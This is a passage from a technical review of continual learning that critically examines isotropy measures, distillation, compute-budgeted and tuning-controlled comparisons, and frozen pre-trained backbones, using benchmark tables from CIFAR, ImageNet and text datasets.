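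The third measure is a ratio of distances. Mahalanobis distance divides the difference between two points by the spread of the data in each direction:

d(a, b) = √[(a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix. A gap of 3 counts as 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 3, and as 3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is the average distance between class means divided by the average distance between two images of the same class.

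In many dimensions, classes can be well separated even when the ratio is near 1, which Lanza and colleagues take as a sign of overlap. Suppose two classes are round Gaussian clouds in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Two images of the same class are then about √(2 · 512) = 32 apart. If the class means are 10 apart, the ratio is only 0.31. The boundary halfway between the means is still five standard deviations from each, so a linear classifier would misclassify fewer than one image in a million.

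### The number of classes limits the score

Full neural collapse of K classes produces a simplex ETF, which has equal variance in K − 1 directions and none in the others. Setting k = K − 1 in the formulas for k equal directions therefore gives the scores.

| Fully collapsed features | IsoScore, D = 128 | IsoScore, D = 512 | IsoEntropy, D = 128 | IsoEntropy, D = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes (9 directions) | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
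| 100 classes (99 directions) | 0.772 | 0.192 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

A linear classifier could be perfect in both rows. Lanza and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were less isotropic and much more accurate than their CIFAR-100 networks, which they count as evidence against a link between isotropy and accuracy. But ten well-separated classes need fewer directions than a hundred, and CIFAR-10 is the easier dataset, so one would expect this result even if isotropy helped.

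Noise can also raise the score. For the ten collapsed classes in 512 dimensions, IsoScore rises from 0.016 to 0.040 when every direction gains random variation with 1% of the variance of each of the nine useful directions, though the added variation carries no information about the classes.

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) makes the stronger claim that a set of points cannot be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters. Mickus and Attieh trained word and sentence embeddings directly on four classification tasks. As training went on, the clusters became clearer and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. But the general claim is too strong. Three classes collapsed onto the corners of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions are perfectly clustered, and their variance is the same in both directions, so IsoScore is 1. The proof misses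 this case because it drops the length of the variance vector when it simplifies a cosine. Isotropy and clustering do conflict when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, as with CIFAR-10.

The interpretation of these scores depends on whether they describe ResNet-18's 512 features or the 128-dimensional embedding that the projection head produces from them. Lanza and colleagues do not state which they measured, but their numbers fit the 512 features better. After two tasks, Co2L had an IsoScore of 0.0230 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1353 on CIFAR-100. With D = 512, these correspond to participation ratios of about 13 and 70, fairly close to the 9 and 99 of full collapse. With D = 128, they correspond to about 4 and 18. This is still possible, since a network could separate ten classes with 84% accuracy using four effective directions if its class means were very uneven.

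### What distillation and prototypes contribute

The experiments trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the classes split into two equal tasks, three tasks of 40%, 30% and 30%, or five equal tasks. The first task always lasted 500 epochs. Later tasks lasted 250 epochs in the two-task split, 150 in the three-task split and 100 in the five-task split, and joint training lasted 1,000. A linear classifier was then trained on the frozen features for 100 epochs, as in Co2L.

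Lanza and colleagues chose a buffer of 800 images for CIFAR-100 to match the number of images per class in their CIFAR-10 buffer, which holds 200 images, or 20 per class, at the end of training. But 800 images across 100 classes is 8 per class, and matching CIFAR-10 would have taken 2,000 images.

| Final accuracy (%) | SupCon | SupCP | Co2L | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 tasks | 75.88 | 78.24 | 84.27 | 86.94 |
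| CIFAR-10, 3 tasks | 62.95 | 64.80 | 77.22 | 78.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 47.58 | 54.47 | 70.64 | 72.14 |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 94.98 | 94.93 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, 2 tasks | 51.65 | 55.89 | 56.37 | 58.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 tasks | 43.38 | 46.69 | 48.96 | 50.38 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 36.19 | 41.87 | 42.66 | 44.81 |
| CIFAR-100, joint training | 70.24 | 73.97 | – | – |

NCI has the best accuracy in all six continual settings, and subtracting the columns shows where the gains come from.

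| Points gained | IRD added to SupCon | SupProto added to SupCon | SupProto and PIRD added to Co2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 tasks | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 tasks | 14.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 23.1 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 tasks | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 tasks | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 6.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from distillation. With five tasks, adding prototypes to SupCon improves the result by 6.9 points, though SupCP has a standard deviation of 4 points. When IRD is already present, adding prototypes improves it by only 1.5 points.

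On CIFAR-100 the two contributions are nearly equal. But SupProto also raised the accuracy of joint training by 3.7 points on CIFAR-100, while it made no difference on CIFAR-10, so much of its benefit on CIFAR-100 may have little to do with forgetting. SupProto may help joint training on CIFAR-100 because a batch of 512 images contains only about five images of each class when all hundred classes train together, and class means give SupCon a steadier target than so few images can.

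NCI beats Co2L by 1.4 to 2.7 points. The 1.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 with five tasks is close to Co2L's standard deviation of 1.2, but NCI led in all six settings, which is unlikely to be chance. Similar ideas have gained much more elsewhere. FNC², which partly inspired NCI, beat Co2L by 7 points on CIFAR-10 with the same buffer size in its developers' own experiments, though their Co2L baseline was 5 points weaker than the one Lanza and colleagues used. Lanza and colleagues did not run FNC².

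### Where geometry and accuracy disagree

On CIFAR-10, the losses without distillation (SupCon and SupCP) had much lower isotropy after three or five tasks than under joint training. With Co2L and NCI, isotropy was roughly the same for two tasks as for five. Lanza and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting also preserves isotropy. A possible explanation is that the last of the five tasks has only two classes, which one direction can separate, so a network that retains only the features needed for that task loses variance in the other directions. Distillation preserves the relations among the old classes, and therefore the directions that separate them.

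The CIFAR-100 results do not follow this pattern. SupCP, which does not use distillation, was the most isotropic of the four methods in every continual setting, but it was 2.9 to 3.7 points less accurate than NCI and slightly less accurate than Co2L. Lanza and colleagues suggest that SupProto spreads a hundred classes more evenly than the other losses do. If so, a network can space its class means evenly without placing the images of old classes near the right means.

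The 2026 paper also reports that isotropy falls notably with more tasks for every method except NCI. Its figures for Co2L support this on CIFAR-100, where IsoScore falls from 0.135 with two tasks to 0.112 with three and 0.084 with five. On CIFAR-10, however, IsoScore barely changes for the same task counts (0.0230, 0.0223 and 0.0233), while accuracy falls from 84% to 71%.

The distance ratio ranks the methods differently again.

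| Ratio of between-class to within-class distance | SupCon | SupCP | Co2L | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 10.86 | 2.48 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2 tasks | 2.52 | 1.42 | 2.90 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-100, joint training | 3.32 | 2.35 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, 2 tasks | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.94 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.11 |

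Co2L has the highest ratio in every continual setting, but NCI has the highest accuracy. With joint training on CIFAR-10, SupCon's ratio is more than four times SupCP's, though their accuracies differ by 0.05 points. The ratio fails as a way to compare methods, but within each method, on both datasets, it falls along with accuracy as the number of tasks grows. Lanza and colleagues had expected the ratio to rise with isotropy or accuracy, and they overstate the mismatch when they report that it did so in no case.

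The low ratios for SupCP and NCI are unexpected, since SupProto pulls images towards their class means and should make classes more compact. The pull may act mainly on the embeddings, while the ratio may be measured on the backbone's features. Mahalanobis distance also divides by the variance, which inflates small differences along directions the network hardly uses, so a class that is compact in Euclidean distance can look spread out.

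### Rewarding isotropy directly

To test whether more isotropy would help, Lanza and colleagues added a penalty to Co2L:

loss = asymmetric SupCon + IRD + λ_iso · (1 − IsoScore*)

IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore designed for training, which Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) introduced in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*. The ordinary score is unreliable on small batches, so IsoScore* mixes the batch's covariance matrix with one estimated from a much larger sample:

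Σ_mixed = (1 − ζ) · Σ_batch + ζ · Σ_sample

and computes the score from the mixture. Rudman and Eickhoff took 250,000 word-token vectors for the larger sample and refreshed it after every epoch. Without this correction, the performance of their models fell by up to about 6%. They could push isotropy up or down by changing the sign of the weight, and pushing it down improved results for most of the three language models and nine tasks they tried. Lanza and colleagues pushed it up, and they give neither ζ nor the size of the larger sample.

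The table lists IsoScore and final accuracy for four weights. The rows with λ_iso = 0 are plain Co2L.

| IsoScore / accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 2 tasks | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 2 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_iso = 0 | 0.023 / 84.3 | 0.023 / 70.6 | 0.135 / 56.4 | 0.084 / 42.7 |
| λ_iso = 0.5 | 0.020 / 81.0 | 0.969 / 14.7 | 0.149 / 42.5 | 0.088 / 42.3 |
| λ_iso = 1 | 0.020 / 84.3 | 0.664 / 25.9 | 0.164 / 56.7 | 0.092 / 41.8 |
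| λ_iso = 2 | 0.021 / 84.2 | 0.875 / 31.4 | 0.197 / 57.1 | 0.100 / 42.4 |

With five tasks on CIFAR-10, the isotropy penalty dominated training. At λ_iso = 0.5, the features were almost perfectly isotropic, but accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The result for λ_iso = 1 is an average of very different runs. Its IsoScore has a standard deviation of 0.528, which is consistent with three runs, two scoring near 0.97 and one near 0.05.

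The small number of classes per task probably made this failure more likely. When the features of a two-class task collapse fully, they vary in one direction only, so their IsoScore is 0 and the penalty opposes the collapse that SupCon encourages. At a temperature of 0.5 and a batch of 512 images, separating two classes perfectly lowers the SupCon loss by only about 0.7 per anchor compared with having no class structure, while separating twenty lowers it by about 1.8. The penalty can fall by almost λ_iso. This is only part of the explanation, because λ_iso = 2 did no harm with three tasks, where later tasks have three classes each.

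Outside that setting, the penalty mostly had little or no effect on accuracy. Of the 18 combinations of dataset, split and non-zero weight, 13 ended between 1.7 points below plain Co2L and 0.7 points above it. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, IsoScore rose from 0.084 to 0.100, which would be an increase from about 44 effective directions to 52 if D = 512, and accuracy stayed within a point. The other large drop, to 42.5% on CIFAR-100 with two tasks, occurred only at λ_iso = 0.5. Accuracy was slightly above the baseline at both larger weights, so the 42.5% figure looks like an error or a training failure unrelated to isotropy.

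Lanza and colleagues write that the penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 with two exceptions. Their table shows three, because the text omits the 56.7% at λ_iso = 1 with two tasks. The penalty also beat plain Co2L in two CIFAR-10 settings, and all five gains were under one percentage point. A fairer reading is that the penalty didn't help in most settings and lowered accuracy severely in one.

The experiment covers one architecture, two datasets of tiny images, one buffer size per dataset and apparently three runs per setting. It supports only the conclusions that isotropy does not predict which of these four methods is more accurate and that this penalty did not improve Co2L. It does not test whether isotropy would help a method that controls for the number of classes. Such a method could, for instance, reward equal variance only among the K − 1 directions that separate the K classes seen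 so far.

The motivation also mixes up the shape of each class's cluster with the spread of all the features together. Lanza and colleagues point to two-dimensional plots in which each class forms a round cluster after joint training and an elongated one after training in tasks. Roundness depends on the variation within each class, but IsoScore is computed over all the features together and depends mainly on how the class means are spread. The experiment with the regulariser therefore does not test whether rounder clusters would help.

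### Effective rank and forgetting

Other studies from 2026 count the directions that a network uses and ask whether forgetting comes from losing them. In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) use the effective rank:

eRank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i are the singular values of a matrix, divided by their sum. IsoEntropy is almost the same quantity on a different scale, except that it uses variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred features. For features with variances 9 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.2, the exponential of the entropy of the variances is 1.4, and eRank is 1.8. Figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

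Zhu and Jin trained four kinds of network with plain fine-tuning, LwF or replay of up to 2,000 images, and tracked the eRank of the last hidden layer's activations and of the weights. Two small networks learned handwritten digits in five tasks. A ResNet-18 and a recurrent network learned CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five classes.

Under fine-tuning, activation eRank declined as forgetting grew. In the simplest network, it fell from about 45 after the second task to about 12 after the fourth. Replay kept it high or raised it. LwF kept activation eRank stable, but the weights still lost rank. On CIFAR-100, LwF's weights lost more rank in the early layers of ResNet-18 than those of any other model, including the fine-tuned ones. Zhu and Jin conclude that loss of rank in the weights and activations drives forgetting.

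The paper's own LwF result makes it hard to accept that rank loss in the weights causes forgetting. ResNet-18 reached about 60% accuracy with LwF and about 20% with fine-tuning, although LwF's early weights had lost more rank. For the activations, the evidence is that two curves move together, and no experiment changes rank while leaving the rest of training alone.

The accuracies need to be read with caution because the network was probably choosing only among the classes of each task, a much easier test than the class-incremental one Zhu and Jin describe. On CIFAR-100, replay reached nearly 80%, more than the 70% to 74% that Lanza and colleagues measured with joint training. Fine-tuning ended at about 20%, which is what guessing among five classes gives.

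Trivedi and Melwani (2026) report evidence against the rank explanation in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, a follow-up to their work on accessibility. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes and computed the participation ratio of each block's features.

| | After task 1 | After task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on task 1 (%) | 77.0 | 9.4 |
| Participation ratio, block 1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
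| Participation ratio, block 2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Participation ratio, block 3 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Participation ratio, block 4 (final features) | 11.4 | 9.1 |

The final features lost two of their eleven effective directions while accuracy on the first task collapsed. With D = 512, this corresponds to a drop in IsoScore from 0.020 to 0.016. For both the first and tenth tasks, the number of directions is close to the nine that ten classes need, so the network seems to have replaced its old directions while keeping about as many as the current task requires. The average angle between the old and new main directions was 65 degrees, and counting directions cannot detect this change.

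The number of classes may also explain the paper's central finding. Trivedi and Melwani fitted a linear probe for the first task after each stage and found that about eight directions of the probe's weight matrix were always enough to keep 90% of its accuracy. They interpret this as a stable structure that preserves old knowledge. But a linear classifier for ten classes needs at most nine directions, whatever the features are, so it is unsurprising that the number stays between seven and nine.

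How far features move may be a better sign of forgetting than the number of directions they span. In *Geometry of Forgetting*, Kazanskii (2026) measured how far each image's representation moves during later training. Larger movement was strongly associated with forgetting on several benchmarks and sometimes came before the loss of accuracy. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a term to replay methods to match old and new representations, which is a form of feature distillation.

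### Isotropy in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, usually by making it produce similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same image. The case for isotropy is stronger there because the classes the network will later have to separate are unknown during training. *LeJEPA* (2025) proves that isotropic Gaussian embeddings minimise the risk of prediction errors across broad families of later tasks. Its training method therefore adds a regulariser, SIGReg, that projects the embeddings onto random directions and penalises departures from a standard Gaussian in each projection.

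A class-incremental learner is partly in the same position, since it doesn't know its future classes. But it knows its old ones, and for K known classes full collapse is an ideal arrangement that uses only K − 1 directions. Isotropy and full collapse conflict whenever there are fewer classes than dimensions.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute the argument for isotropy in self-supervised learning as well. They note that the proof concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, while natural tasks have structure that uneven features can exploit. They also show that SIGReg does not enforce the isotropy it targets. They built batches of 256 embeddings that occupied only 48 of 64 dimensions, and the test behind SIGReg accepted every batch as isotropic. When the embeddings occupied only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of the batches.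 Larger batches improved the test, but more random directions did not. Throughout training, the participation ratio of LeJEPA's embeddings stayed far below the number of dimensions.

The alignment part of the loss also works against isotropy. It penalises differences between the embeddings of two versions of an image, and the penalty grows with the square of the embeddings' length. The network can lower the penalty by giving shorter embeddings to ambiguous images, whose versions differ most. Length then depends on direction, which cannot happen in an isotropic Gaussian.

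Das and Chaudhari compared regularisers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SIGReg reached a linear-probe accuracy of 78.9%. A regulariser that controlled the distributions of the embeddings' lengths and directions, and forced the two to be independent, reached 80.0%. Dropping the independence condition raised accuracy to 81.0%. This best version still spreads the directions evenly, so the result is stronger evidence against an exact Gaussian target than against using many directions.

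All of these networks trained on their whole dataset at once. In *On the Geometry of Forgetting in Continual Self-Supervised Learning*, Chakravarthy split CIFAR-100 into five tasks and trained a ResNet-18 with each of three self-supervised losses. The paper measures the ratio of the variance between different images to the variance between altered versions of the same image. Under plain sequential training, this ratio fell from about 0.24 to 0.16 with Barlow Twins, a loss that makes features uncorrelated. It also fell with VICReg, a related loss, before partly recovering. With SimCLR, a contrastive loss that pushes different images apart, it rose from about 0.36 to 0.45.

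Chakravarthy concludes that the structure separating classes degrades fastest in all three methods. However, the ratio rose for SimCLR, the only loss for which it did, which contradicts this conclusion. The ratio also uses no labels, so it measures how far apart images are, not how well their classes separate. Replay raised probe accuracy by two to three points for each loss and left the main directions of different tasks further apart in the final network. SimCLR had the highest probe accuracy.

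## Distillation under compute limits, untuned settings and pre-trained networks

Most of the methods described so far were trained from random weights for as long as their developers chose, often with settings tuned on the same benchmark used for the paper's reported results. Several studies since 2023 have changed these conditions, and most of these studies make distillation look less useful.

### Equal training budgets

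Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, argued that researchers had been limiting storage when they should have limited computation. They estimated that storing ImageNet's 33 GB of images costs 66 cents a month, while training a method such as LUCIR or PODNet on them costs about $500 in GPU time. They let every method keep all the old images but gave each the same amount of computation at every step.

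The experiments started from a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In two tests it learned 1,000 more classes from 1.2 million images over 20 steps, with the images arriving class by class in one test and in random order in the other. In a third test it learned to recognise landmarks from 580,000 photographs, ordered by upload date. Each step allowed 400 training iterations on the ImageNet data and 100 on the landmarks, with 1,500 images per iteration. At the fifth ImageNet step, 400 iterations cover 600,000 images, or only 40% of the 1.5 million stored by then.

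The baseline was plain replay, trained with cross-entropy on batches drawn evenly from all the classes seen. The distillation runs used the same batches and added one of four losses, including LUCIR's cosine penalty and Dark Experience Replay's squared distance between logits.

Distillation takes more compute per iteration than plain replay because the teacher must also process every batch. Training a network takes a forward pass, which computes its outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much compute. The teacher doesn't learn, so it needs only the forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an iteration takes 3 units with plain replay and 4 with distillation, so a budget that allows 400 iterations of replay allows 300 of distillation. Prabhu and colleagues allowed distillation only 267 because they counted the teacher's pass as half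 an iteration, though elsewhere in the same appendix they count a forward pass as a third.

| Accuracy averaged over all steps (%) | Plain replay | Squared-distance distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| New ImageNet classes, class by class | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks | 35.7 | 26.4 |

None of the four losses beat plain replay on any of the three streams. On the landmarks, squared distance finished 11.4 points behind replay with 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points behind with 400, so much of the deficit comes from too few iterations. The missing 33 iterations might explain a one-point gap on ImageNet but are unlikely to explain a nine-point gap on landmarks. The landmark test used the ImageNet settings unchanged, which may have hurt distillation more than replay because distillation has an extra weight to set.

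Cutting iterations to account for a teacher's compute is not appropriate for every method. Dark Experience Replay stores its old logits and never runs a teacher, so it would have qualified for the full 400 iterations. The comparison also left out Co2L's relation distillation.

The design removes the usual reason for distillation, which is that old data are no longer available. Prabhu and colleagues argue that a replay buffer already breaks any rule that requires deletion, and that attackers can reconstruct training images from a trained network. The first argument applies to iCaRL and Co2L, which keep a buffer, but not to LwF, which doesn't. In 2026 experiments, Hess and colleagues found that distillation without stored images reached linear-probe accuracies close to those of replay with a 15% buffer. Linear probes test only the features, so this result doesn't show whether distillation also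 protects the classifier.

*LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, criticises papers for counting storage inconsistently and proposes one budget for everything a method keeps. The saved teacher would be a large item in that budget. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up 45 MB at four bytes each, as much as 14,500 CIFAR images. However, a method needs this second copy of the network only during training, whereas it must keep a replay buffer between tasks.

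Some methods reduce the computation that distillation requires. *Latent Distillation for Continual Object Detection at the Edge* (2024) freezes the lower layers, so that the student and teacher can share them and only the upper layers run twice. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) replays fewer images during each task and adds a short phase afterwards to restore old knowledge, with logit distillation in both phases. Distillation also involves a trade-off outside continual learning. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), small language models learned more from the same amount of text with a teacher than without one, but they used computation less efficiently in two of three pairings.

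### Settings chosen on other data

Researchers usually choose a learning rate or a distillation weight by running the whole sequence of tasks many times, then report the best settings' accuracy on the same sequence. A system in use can't do this because its later tasks have not arrived yet. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, separated tuning from evaluation. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on one dataset, each with five class orders. They then trained with the best combination on different classes, split into tasks in the same way.

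The table gives final accuracy on the second dataset. WA, BiC and PODNet use distillation. FOSTER and MEMO add new parts to the network as classes arrive, and FOSTER then compresses the result by distillation. The last row shows a method that Cha and Cho call DER, which adds a whole backbone for every task. It is unrelated to Dark Experience Replay.

| Final accuracy (%) | Tuned and tested on ImageNet, 10 equal tasks | Tuned on CIFAR, tested on ImageNet, 10 equal tasks | Tuned on CIFAR, tested on ImageNet, half the classes first |
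|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.27 | 42.51 | 46.30 |
| iCaRL | 42.44 | 42.44 | 46.21 |
| BiC | 58.77 | 49.52 | 46.26 |
| WA | 59.89 | 53.64 | 61.47 |
| PODNet | 57.48 | 51.70 | 64.30 |
| FOSTER | 61.46 | 62.09 | 69.86 |
| MEMO | 61.94 | 54.91 | 51.40 |
| New backbone for every task | 70.23 | 63.40 | 70.68 |

iCaRL did no better than plain replay in any column, and BiC lost its advantage when half the classes came first. WA and PODNet stayed 9 to 18 points ahead of replay, even with settings from a different dataset. That is good news for distillation, though both methods also correct or redesign the classifier, and the study has no versions of them without distillation.

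On the ImageNet classes used for tuning, the recent methods FOSTER and MEMO had higher average incremental accuracy than the older WA, BiC and PODNet. On the new ImageNet classes, they had lower averages than all three (68.4% and 71.4%, against 71.8% to 72.9%). FOSTER and MEMO still had slightly higher final accuracy on the new classes, so Cha and Cho's conclusion that the older methods are clearly better in that test holds only for the average over the sequence. BEEF, another recent method, sometimes failed to train at all.

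Tuning also changed the baselines' results a great deal. On the ImageNet classes used for tuning, BiC reached 39.6% with the default settings of a standard software library, below plain replay, and 54.2% with tuned settings. PODNet rose from 46.7% to 55.4%. These gains are much larger than the leads in many published comparisons, including Co2L's lead of one or two points over baseline results copied from another paper.

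The protocol takes 150 training runs to tune one method for one kind of sequence, and it assumes that the number of tasks is known in advance. A scheme that uses less compute may be good enough. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compared several tuning schemes and found that choosing the settings on the first task alone worked about as well as any other. No Forgetting Learning tuned its baselines this way, so the tuning probably doesn't explain their weak results.

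Two later papers found further reasons why rankings vary. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) reports that the order of methods depends on how much of the network one trains. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) criticises testing on only about three random class orders. One can divide 100 classes into ten ordered tasks of ten in about 10⁹² ways, and in cases small enough to check every order, the random samples missed the best and worst results. The precision of an average depends on how much results differ between orders and how many orders one samples, not on how many are possible, but three orders give very little information about the worst case.

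### Frozen pre-trained backbones

Features drift only if the backbone's weights change. With a frozen backbone, an image has the same feature vector after the last task as after the first, so a class mean computed in the second task stays correct. Freezing worked badly in Masana and colleagues' test, where the backbone had learned only ten classes, but a backbone pre-trained on millions of varied images has much more general features.

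Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, tested the simplest version, SimpleCIL. It uses iCaRL's nearest-mean rule, computes each mean from all of a class's training images, and involves no further training. Every method in the table started from the same vision transformer, trained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K, and used no stored images.

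| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | CUB (birds) | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.17 | 13.96 | 10.79 |
| Fine-tuning of small added layers only | 49.32 | 52.99 | 40.28 |
| LwF | 41.07 | 32.03 | 26.47 |
| SimpleCIL | 81.26 | 86.73 | 54.55 |
| SimpleCIL after adapting on the first task | 85.15 | 86.73 | 64.33 |

SimpleCIL scored about twice as high as LwF or better on all three datasets. LwF also scored lower than fine-tuning that changed only small added layers, called adapters, and had no protection against forgetting. So penalizing output changes worked less well here than leaving most of the pre-trained weights alone. SimpleCIL's absolute scores may be inflated, because ImageNet-21K probably contains many of the classes that the benchmarks treat as new.

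Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, avoided that overlap for images by using DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They also improved the classifier. A class mean ignores how much the features vary within a class, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this into account. It keeps one mean μ_m per class and a single covariance matrix S for all the classes, and scores class m by

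x · S⁻¹μ_m − ½ μ_m · S⁻¹μ_m

Suppose the cat mean is (1, 2), the dog mean is (−1, −2), and within each class the first feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second of 5. An image with features (1, −5) has a squared distance of 49 to the cat mean and 13 to the dog mean, so the nearest-mean rule classifies it as a dog. LDA divides each squared difference by that feature's variance, which gives the noisy second feature less weight. The distances become 1.96 for cat and 16.36 for dog, so LDA classifies the image as a cat.

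When a new class arrives, the update is

S ← (N_old / N) · S + (1 / N) · Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the new class's images, μ is their mean, and N_old and N are the total numbers of images before and after. The result is the same as if all the classes had been present from the start, whatever their order. This means that there is nothing to forget, and old and new classes are on a common scale without any stored images. Accuracy still falls as classes accumulate, but only because there are more of them to confuse.

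The full method, KLDA, first maps the features to 5,000 new ones, each the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the originals plus a random shift. The dot product of two mapped vectors approximates exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where x and x′ are the original vectors, so a boundary between classes that is straight in the new features can be curved in the original ones. In the main tests, KLDA sorted sentences into classes such as types of customer request, with the language model BART as the backbone.

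| Final accuracy on text (%) | CLINC, 150 classes | Banking, 77 classes | DBpedia, 70 classes | HWU, 64 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.06 | 31.80 | 43.45 | 30.95 |
| Distillation of old outputs | 36.33 | 27.40 | 42.10 | 25.46 |
| Class means | 83.60 | 71.10 | 75.70 | 73.30 |
| LDA | 93.71 | 89.09 | 93.42 | 86.41 |
| KLDA | 95.90 | 92.23 | 94.13 | 87.27 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 95.33 | 91.36 | 94.83 | 88.60 |

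Distillation did worse than no protection against forgetting on every dataset. KLDA came within 1.4 points of joint fine-tuning and beat it twice, so joint fine-tuning on about 10,000 sentences is not a true upper bound. Most of KLDA's gain over class means alone came from the covariance matrix, and the random features added 0.7 to 3.1 points. KLDA took about 10 seconds to train on CLINC, compared with 4 minutes for joint fine-tuning and 11 to 23 minutes for the sequential methods.

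| Final accuracy on images (%) | KLDA | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.45 | 98.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.81 | 90.30 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 83.18 | 86.43 |
| Stanford Cars | 87.45 | 87.47 |

These figures, for the larger of two DINOv2 models, are far above anything that networks trained from scratch reached in earlier sections. The comparison is uneven because DINOv2, unlike the ResNets, learned from a vast image collection. Still, someone who can use such a model has little reason to train a small network from scratch and use distillation to limit forgetting.

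### Where frozen features fall short

Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, go further and argue that a continual learner need not learn new features. Changing shared features causes forgetting, and giving each task its own features gives one object several representations that are hard to compare. They compare the frozen model to an adult who learns to recognize a new dog breed from familiar features such as fur and ear shape. In November 2026, *TAP* further supported this view with competitive results from frozen CLIP models, which were pre-trained on images and their captions.

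Momeni and Liu concede that a pre-trained model may lack the features a specialised field needs. They propose training it further on a large, unlabelled collection of data from that field before the first classes arrive. This requires knowing the field in advance and having the data.

ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, is a mild case from the results above. SimpleCIL reached only 54.55% on it. Training small added layers on the first task, then freezing them and using their features alongside the original ones, added almost ten points. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) gives a harder case, with 100 fixed classes shown in six visual styles. Its frozen-backbone method trailed a competitor only on rough sketches, where the competitor won by retraining its backbone. Adding a trainable layer on top of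 the frozen features made results on the sketches worse, since such a layer can't restore detail that the backbone never extracted.

The classifier on top can also be unreliable. RanPAC, which, like KLDA, projects frozen features into thousands of random dimensions, was the best pre-trained method in most of Cha and Cho's tests. But with settings tuned on ImageNet-R, it averaged 38.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, with a standard deviation of 31 points. An older method that uses plain class means reached 53.9%. KLDA also has a setting to tune, the width σ, which Momeni and colleagues chose by trial for each backbone. When a new domain has no labels, *Source-Free Cross-Domain Continual Learning* (2025) reports that wrong guesses at the missing labels hurt KLDA and that it relies too heavily on what the backbone learned before.

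### What distillation can still do

Distillation is still useful when the backbone has to change. *One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) trains a single adapter on successive tasks inside a pre-trained network. As in the early probing experiments, much of the forgetting came from a classifier that no longer matched the features, not from worse features. The method uses feature distillation to limit feature drift and corrects the old classifier for the drift that remains. The single adapter beat methods that keep one adapter per task, and used a tenth of the energy of one of them, TUNA. Separate adapters helped only when the tasks were clearly distinct.

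Distillation can also help move features towards neural collapse, where a classifier needs only the class means. SCL-PNC, the 2025 method with a frozen base and a growing classifier, combines distillation with neural collapse, though distillation contributed little. Its base had learned only the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and the features of a large pre-trained backbone may need less rearranging than the features of that base.

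A third use of distillation is its original one, making models smaller. *Low-Complexity Inference in Continual Learning via Compressed Knowledge Transfer* (2025) trains a large pre-trained teacher and a compact student side by side on each new task, then uses only the student for inference. Unlike LwF's teacher, this one keeps learning, so it can teach the student new classes as well as old ones, but it needs another way to avoid forgetting. *Continual Distillation Learning for Rehearsal-Free Class-Incremental Learning via Decoupled Prompting* (2024) found that standard distillation helped only a little when the backbone was frozen and learning took place in prompts, which are small sets of trainable inputs. It proposes a separate distillation scheme for that case.

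### Fine-tuning language models

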